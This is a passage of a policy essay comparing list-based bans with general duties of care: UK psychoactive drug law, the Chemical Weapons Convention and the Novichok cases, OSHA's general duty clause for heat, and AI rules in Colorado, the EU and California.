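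Etizolam, a sedative, accounted for most of the Scottish increase. Deaths involving it rose from 100 to 259 in a year. In December 2016, the government's advisers recommended a temporary order against it, but the minister refused because the order would have moved etizolam out of the new Act and made possession in prison legal again. Temporary orders have no possession offence. Etizolam went on the permanent list in June 2017. Its supply was illegal throughout, so listing it earlier might not have saved anyone, but the blanket ban did make ministers less willing to use temporary orders, which are faster than permanent listing.

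The new law also failed to stop new drugs from appearing. Government laboratories identified eight in 2016/17, as many as the year before. A Welsh testing service did find a narrower range on the market, with 73 new drugs in the year after the ban, down from 128 the year before. The Home Office concluded that the "cat and mouse" game had probably not ended. It suggested that chemists still wanted to avoid the older law's heavier penalties and were designing drugs for other countries too. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), an article by the drug reform campaign group Transform, called the findings an admission of extensive failure. This overstates the failure, since the ban ended the open trade and adult use fell, but Transform was right that much of the trade had moved to dealers.

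### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses lists for a different purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its chemical action can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. This ban, which diplomats call the *general purpose criterion*, covers even chemicals that nobody had invented in 1993.

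The convention also has three lists, called schedules, which mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more industrial uses and have looser rules.

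Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules because water companies and factories use it so widely. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, concluded that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine on civilians. This breached the convention even though inspectors had never been required to count Syria's chlorine stocks.

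### The Novichok agents

On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. They used one of the Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison.

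No Novichok agent was on the convention's schedules, although a Russian chemist had revealed the programme in the early 1990s. The attack was still illegal, because poisoning people is not a purpose the convention permits. British prosecutors could therefore act without waiting for the schedules to be amended. In September 2018, they announced charges against two Russian men that included using and possessing a chemical weapon, under the British law that implements the convention.

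The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1, and Russia made a separate proposal. In November 2019, the convention's members adopted changes based on both proposals, the first additions to the schedules since the treaty began. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. From then on, countries had to declare any stocks and production sites, and inspectors had clear authority to check them.

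The new entries soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that the chemical resembled the newly listed Novichok agents but was not on the schedules. Using it was still illegal under the general ban.

The convention's ban did not ensure enforcement, however. Russia denied both attacks and refused to extradite the Salisbury suspects. A broad ban can also reach further than lawmakers intended. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the American law implementing the convention against a woman who put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and letterbox, causing a minor burn on the rival's thumb. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, reading into the law a limit that its definition lacked, because it doubted that Congress had meant to treat such a local crime as chemical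 warfare.

### What carries over to AI

A forensic laboratory can compare a powder with a family definition and get the same answer whoever owns it. An inspector with a copy of a chatbot often cannot tell whether a customer uses it to tutor children, collect debts or keep lonely people company, because that depends on instructions and circumstances outside the software. Legislators can therefore write family definitions for some parts of AI much more easily than for others. A chip's processing performance is measurable, and an inspector can see whether a program scores each job applicant, but there is no comparable test for manipulating someone into a harmful decision.

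Dangerous capabilities are somewhere in between. Testers can check whether a model finds software flaws, much as laboratories check whether a compound is psychoactive. But unlike a molecule's structure, a model's capabilities can change after the test, because a developer can update the model overnight or a user can give it new tools. A family definition based on capabilities would therefore need repeated tests and rules about how hard the testers must try.

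AI laws could copy one feature of the HALT Fentanyl Act. The Act lets the government publish a list of substances that fit its family definition, but leaving a substance off the list does not make it legal. An AI regulator could likewise publish examples of covered products to give firms better notice, while the definition would still cover any unlisted product that met it.

Copying Britain's blanket ban would be much riskier. Few people needed a new psychoactive substance that Parliament had not exempted, and the Home Office found no sign that the ban had disrupted legitimate trade. Useful new AI products, however, appear constantly. If the law banned all AI that influences people's decisions except for listed uses, an AI medical adviser or reading tutor might have to wait for an exemption. The list of exemptions would still lag behind the technology, and the delay would keep useful products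 from the people they could help.

The British shops are a more encouraging precedent. The police could find the shops and their owners, and most of the shops stopped selling without a prosecution. The authorities can also find most companies that sell AI, so a broad law could change those companies' behaviour even if it did little about criminals who run downloaded models on their own computers.

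The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests another way to use lists in AI law. Under the EU AI Act, a use left out of Annex III usually carries no duty to manage its risks. Under the Convention, a chemical left off the schedules is exempt only from the declarations and routine checks specific to listed chemicals, and using it as a weapon is still banned. An AI law could similarly use compute thresholds and lists of uses to decide who must report to the government and accept inspections, while imposing a general duty on everyone. If the list omitted a harmful use, the regulator would have less information, but the harmful conduct would still be unlawful.

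A general duty for AI could not simply copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban, which depends on purpose. The way a chemical is used, or the amount a country holds, can reveal its purpose. Nobody has an innocent reason to put nerve agent on a door handle, and a country with many tonnes of it cannot plausibly claim to be testing gas masks. Purpose is harder to infer with AI, because the same model can find software flaws for a bank's security team or for a thief. Many AI harms, such as biased hiring scores, are also accidental, so the law would have to require care as well as forbid acting with bad intentions.

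## How general duties work in practice

If a law requires firms to take care with AI, someone has to decide what care means for hiring software or a companion app. Regulators can publish guidance, which explains how they interpret the duty but usually isn't legally binding. They can also approve a code of practice, and the statute determines how much protection a firm gets by following it. Standards bodies write technical specifications, such as a method for measuring bias in hiring software. Courts make the final decision, but each ruling settles one dispute and often comes years after the harm.

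A duty can stay vague for a long time if all of these are slow to arrive. American workplace law is the longest-running example of an agency relying on a general duty because it lacked specific rules.

### The general duty clause

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires American employers to follow the detailed standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues. It also contains a *general duty clause*, which requires them to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause is meant for dangers that no standard covers.

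The standards have become outdated. OSHA adopted most of its workplace chemical exposure limits in 1971, many of them from a list that a private body of hygienists published in 1968. In 1989 it tried to tighten 212 limits and add 164 new ones in a single rule. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that workers faced a significant risk and that the new limit was feasible. The 1971 limits came back into force, and most still apply.

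The general duty clause does little to make up for outdated standards. An employer that meets a specific standard normally satisfies the general duty for the same hazard, however old the standard is. In 1987 a court made an exception for employers who know that a standard is too weak to protect their workers, but OSHA has to prove that they knew. Workers can therefore have less protection under an outdated limit than they would if there were no limit and the general duty applied.

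Where no standard exists, OSHA has to prove four things in every case. Its 2024 proposed rule, *Heat Injury and Illness Prevention in Outdoor and Indoor Work Settings*, lists them: the employer failed to remove a hazard its workers were exposed to, the hazard was recognised, it was causing or likely to cause death or serious injury, and there was a feasible way to eliminate or materially reduce it. Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* adds that OSHA must also show that the employer knew or should have known of the violation. In Britain, by contrast, the accused firm has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Safety+Health's *OSHA’s General Duty Clause* gives the four-part test as one reason why the clause accounts for so few of OSHA's citations, the formal notices that accuse an employer of a violation.

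Suppose an AI regulator had the same clause and wanted to stop a companion app from messaging lonely teenagers every day. It would have to prove that the firm or its industry recognised the messages as a hazard, that they were likely to cause serious harm, and that a practical change would materially reduce that harm. A firm with a new kind of product could reply that nobody had recognised the danger yet. This makes the American clause weakest against new hazards, which supporters of general duties expect a duty to cover from the start.

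### Citations for heat

Heat is a fair test of OSHA's general duty clause because it is widely known to be deadly and OSHA has no specific standard for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 1,042 deaths from environmental heat at work between 1992 and 2022, about 34 a year, and OSHA thinks the official figures miss many cases. Between 1986 and 2023, OSHA issued at least 348 heat citations under the clause, about nine a year.

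Employers can contest a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body. One case began in August 2012, when a temporary worker collapsed on his first day on an Ohio roof and later died. In 2019 the commission ruled for the roofing company, finding that OSHA had proved neither a hazard nor a feasible remedy.

A second case concerned seven letter carriers in five cities who needed medical treatment while delivering mail in the summer of 2016. According to OSHRC, OSHA had issued the Postal Service five citations by January 2017. OSHRC ruled on them in February 2023. The law firm Jackson Lewis reports that it accepted that the conditions were hazardous but threw out four of the five because OSHA had not proved a feasible and effective remedy.

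The commission has suggested that OSHA needs a heat standard. With one, OSHA would have to prove only once, when writing the rule, that heat above a certain level is dangerous. Under the general duty clause, it has to prove this again in each case, whether the work is on a roof or a postal route. It does so largely through expert witnesses, and it cannot force an employer to change anything until it has proved the danger. OSHA also runs a campaign advising employers to provide water, rest and shade, but they don't have to comply.

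California has had its own heat standard for outdoor work since 2005. According to J. J. Keller Compliance Network, 50 times as many inspections found heat violations there from 2013 to 2017 as federal OSHA inspections did nationwide under the general duty clause. Part of the gap may reflect how often each agency looked for violations, since California has many farm workers and its regulators probably gave heat more attention. Even so, the gap is very large for one state compared with a national agency.

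The general duty protects workers only weakly from heat and ergonomic injuries, but without it they would have no federal protection of comparable breadth, because specific rules have stalled or been repealed. A federal research institute recommended a heat standard in 1972, and two years later 12 of the 15 members of an advisory committee agreed that heat stress warranted one. OSHA proposed a rule half a century after that. Wittenberg (2026), in *Trump worker heat program removes inspection goals*, reports that the Trump administration had taken no action on the proposal since a hearing in June 2025. OSHA finished a rule on ergonomics, meant to prevent repetitive strain and similar injuries, in November 2000, but Congress repealed it four months later and barred OSHA from issuing a similar one without new legislation.

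### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

In May 2024, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed an AI law built around a duty of care, despite his "reservations" (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). The law covered high-risk systems, meaning those that help decide who gets things like jobs, loans, housing or health care. Developers of these systems had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Employers and others who used the systems had the same duty.

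If a firm met the law's requirements on documentation and risk management, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A firm's lawyers would probably have treated those requirements as the real obligation. The general duty would then have mattered mainly when a firm met the requirements but its software still discriminated.

No firm ever had to comply with the duty, which was due to apply from 1 February 2026 until the Colorado General Assembly moved the date to 30 June. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) recounts that legislators had tried and failed to reform the law, and that the governor set up a working group in October 2025 to find a solution. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block the law, objecting in particular to the reasonable-care requirement, according to CFO Dive. On 27 April 2026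 a federal court temporarily barred enforcement while the case continued, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The order did not settle whether the duty was lawful, and in May the legislature repealed the duty, following the working group's proposal almost word for word.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 and mostly consists of specific procedures. For example, a Denver retailer that uses software to score job applicants must tell them so beforehand. If it rejects someone, it must explain within 30 days, in plain language, what part the software played. The applicant can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. That person must have the authority to overrule the software and must look at the relevant evidence rather than simply accept the score.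 The law still contains one open standard, since the retailer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Companies have less room to avoid the new law by redescribing how they use a tool than they do under New York City's law on hiring tools. The new law applies if the tool's score is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, including by ranking applicants. A retailer could not avoid it by saying that its recruiters gave the score, the CV and a phone call equal weight.

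Colorado still imposes a general duty through its older anti-discrimination law, and complying with the new procedures is no defence against it. If a developer and an employer are both at fault for discrimination, a court divides the fault between them, and a contract that shifts one party's share of the liability to the other is generally void. The new law's notices may make the older duty easier to enforce, because a rejected applicant who knows that software scored them has a reason to ask whether it was biased. But the applicant would have to sue under the older law, since only the attorney general can enforce the new one.

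The attorney general will have few extra resources for the task. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming that the work would take the equivalent of one person two days a week. The law applies for only half of that year, so later budgets may be larger. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a firm 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

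Business groups want more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules will come out only shortly before firms have to comply. The attorney general's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise is undefined and not binding, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. The complaint is reasonable, but it shows that replacing a general duty with procedures only shifted the argument over vagueness to the meaning of terms like "materially influence".

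### The EU's duty on systemic risk

The EU has gone further than Colorado, because its open duty on the most capable general-purpose models already applies. Since August 2025, providers of models with systemic risk have had to test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

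A code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework that describes how it will assess risk and what level of risk it would consider unacceptable. The developer must always examine four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then sends the Commission a report on each new model. The developer still decides how much risk it will accept, but it has to commit to that level and justify it to officials.

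Signing the code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, though both must still obey the law. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. That is encouraging, but signing is weak evidence that developers are taking more care, since they may have signed because the code resembled what they already did.

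Following the code also protects developers less than following an approved code protects a British employer. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the code has "limited legal effect" and creates no presumption that a signatory has complied. Developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that a signatory did too little. This is sensible while testing methods are changing so quickly, though it leaves developers less certain that they have complied.

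The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, can first demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself, and then require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

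The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff question developers about their risk assessments and suggest improvements. It held these before August and said that "nothing changes" in this respect once its powers took effect. As of early December, no fine or formal order against a model developer appears to have been made public. Four months is too short to call this a failure. The dialogues may have changed how developers test their models, but outsiders cannot tell because the questions and answers are not public.

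### Binding a developer to its own framework

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must review the framework every year and publish any significant change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

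Holding a developer to its own framework makes enforcement easier, because the attorney general can compare what the developer did with what it promised and need not work out what a careful developer would have done. But it also gives developers a reason to promise little. If one developer promises to delay any model that gives amateurs substantial help in making a pathogen, another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", and both release such a model, the first has clearly broken the law and the second may not have. The second developer must still address the topics that the statute lists and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks, but those requirements are better at preventing empty frameworks than weak ones.

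Publication may partly correct this, because journalists, customers and rival developers can see when a company weakens a commitment, and the company has to give its reasons in public. Under the EU's code, officials see more than the public does and can press for stronger safeguards, but the public has to trust them to do so. The two systems could complement each other for developers that operate in both places.

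### Two European retreats

In July 2026, EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027 and softened the duty on AI literacy.

In the preamble, legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of the national authorities that were supposed to supervise firms. They did not say that the high-risk duties were wrong. Going ahead on time would have risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". For example, a recruitment software firm with no specification for measuring bias might pay consultants to devise a test, then have to repeat the work a year later when the official method comes out.

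Waiting does more harm than the new dates suggest, because the Act mostly exempts products that are already on sale. If a firm sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Firms update AI software often, so many may lose this exemption quickly, but those with the least reason to improve their products would keep it longest.

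Some critics think the postponement did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. He objects to the content of the duties, which a delay will not change. Others think the EU gave up too much. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, opposed the wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of fundamental rights. The civil liberties groups have the better case on timing, since people who apply for jobs in 2027 will lack protections that legislators promised them in 2024. But applying the duties in August 2026 would have helped those applicants only if an authority had been ready to enforce them or firms had complied anyway.

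The second retreat weakened the AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025. Firms had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to support their staff in learning about it. The law firm Steptoe notes that the new text does not require a specific level of literacy.

An accountancy firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft tax advice might train them with a short video that leaves them unaware that chatbots invent sources. That training might well have been inadequate under the old wording, but under the new wording the firm could say that the video supported their learning. Legislators thought that one strict duty could not suit every firm, and wrote that literacy should be a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". But the original duty already required firms to take account of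 their employees' knowledge and how they would use the system, so a bakery would never have needed the same training as a software company.

The Commission had proposed a larger change, which would have dropped the firms' duty and had governments encourage AI literacy instead. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and Parliament and the member states kept an obligation on firms. But they weakened it within days of the date in early August when national authorities were due to begin enforcement, so nobody will find out how the stricter version would have worked.

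### Estimates of delay and compliance

The earlier cost model assumed that half of firms obey a general duty unprompted and that enforcement takes two years. American heat cases allow a rough check of the two-year figure. In both the roofer's case and the letter carriers' case, about six and a half years passed between the incident and the commission's ruling. OSHA issues citations within months, and an employer that accepts one will act much sooner. But an employer that contests a citation in good faith normally does not have to fix the problem until the case ends.

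Compliance is harder to estimate. Wittenberg reports about 7,000 federal heat inspections between April 2022 and December 2024. They led to 60 citations under the clause and 1,392 letters that warned employers of a hazard and recommended changes. If no workplace received both, about four in five received neither. That share may overstate compliance, because an inspector who arrives on a mild day can miss heat hazards. It may also understate compliance among employers in general, because OSHA chose risky industries and many inspections followed complaints.

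If four-fifths of firms comply and a ruling takes six and a half years, the model's average delay would be 0.2 × 6.5 = 1.3 years, not far above the one year in the original example. But the model also assumes that every firm that ignores the duty eventually faces enforcement. OSHA issued only about 22 heat citations a year nationwide during this programme. Most employers who ignore the duty will never receive one, so the true delay is probably much longer.

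No comparable estimate is possible yet for any of the AI duties.

| Duty | When authorities could first enforce it | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Colorado, reasonable care** | Never, as legislators repealed it two years after passing it | None |
| **Colorado, notices and human review** | January 2027 | The attorney general must report actions and correction periods each year from January 2028 |
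| **EU, systemic risk** | August 2026, a year after the duty began | Most relevant developers have signed the code |
| **EU, high-risk systems** | December 2027 at the earliest | None |
| **EU, staff literacy** | August 2026, in its weaker form | No reliable figures |
| **California, published frameworks** | January 2026 | Anyone can read the frameworks, but much of what they promise happens inside the company |

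### Weak duties and weak enforcement

A general duty may achieve little because of its wording, because the agency lacks money, or because the government does not want to enforce it. The heat programme comes close to an experiment on this point. OSHA's heat inspections rose about twelvefold, from about 200 a year before 2022 to an average of roughly 2,500 under the programme, while citations under the clause rose from a long-run average of nine a year to about 22.

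Some of that gap is to be expected, because the earlier inspections mostly followed an illness or a death, when a violation was more likely, while the later ones covered many workplaces where nothing had gone wrong. Still, inspectors found enough cause for concern to send nearly 1,400 warning letters, but they could seldom issue citations. OSHA had the money and determination to inspect, so the main remaining obstacle was probably what it had to prove. Reversing the burden of proof, or defining dangerous heat in a rule, would have helped more than another thousand inspections.

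Enforcement then weakened for lack of will. In April 2026 OSHA removed the programme's goal of doubling inspections and put more emphasis on advising employers. Wittenberg cites figures released by Senator Elizabeth Warren showing that OSHA carried out 19% fewer inspections of all kinds between April and September 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Neither a better-worded duty nor a heat standard would have prevented these changes.

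Colorado's reasonable-care duty failed for political reasons before anyone could test its wording. Opponents had a good argument that it was vague, but the attorney general could have clarified it by issuing rules, as the office is now doing for the new law. The small budget would also have made enforcing the old duty harder than enforcing the new procedures, because checking that an employer sent a notice takes far less work than proving careless discrimination.

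In the EU, the high-risk duties stalled mainly because those responsible for preparing for them, including governments that had voted for the law, had not done enough. Funding may be the next problem. The AI Office already supervised AI models, and the July amendments also made it responsible for many AI systems that developers build on their own models and for AI inside the largest online platforms. Legislators wrote in the preamble that the Commission should give the office adequate funds and enough permanent technical staff, but they left the amount to the budget negotiations.
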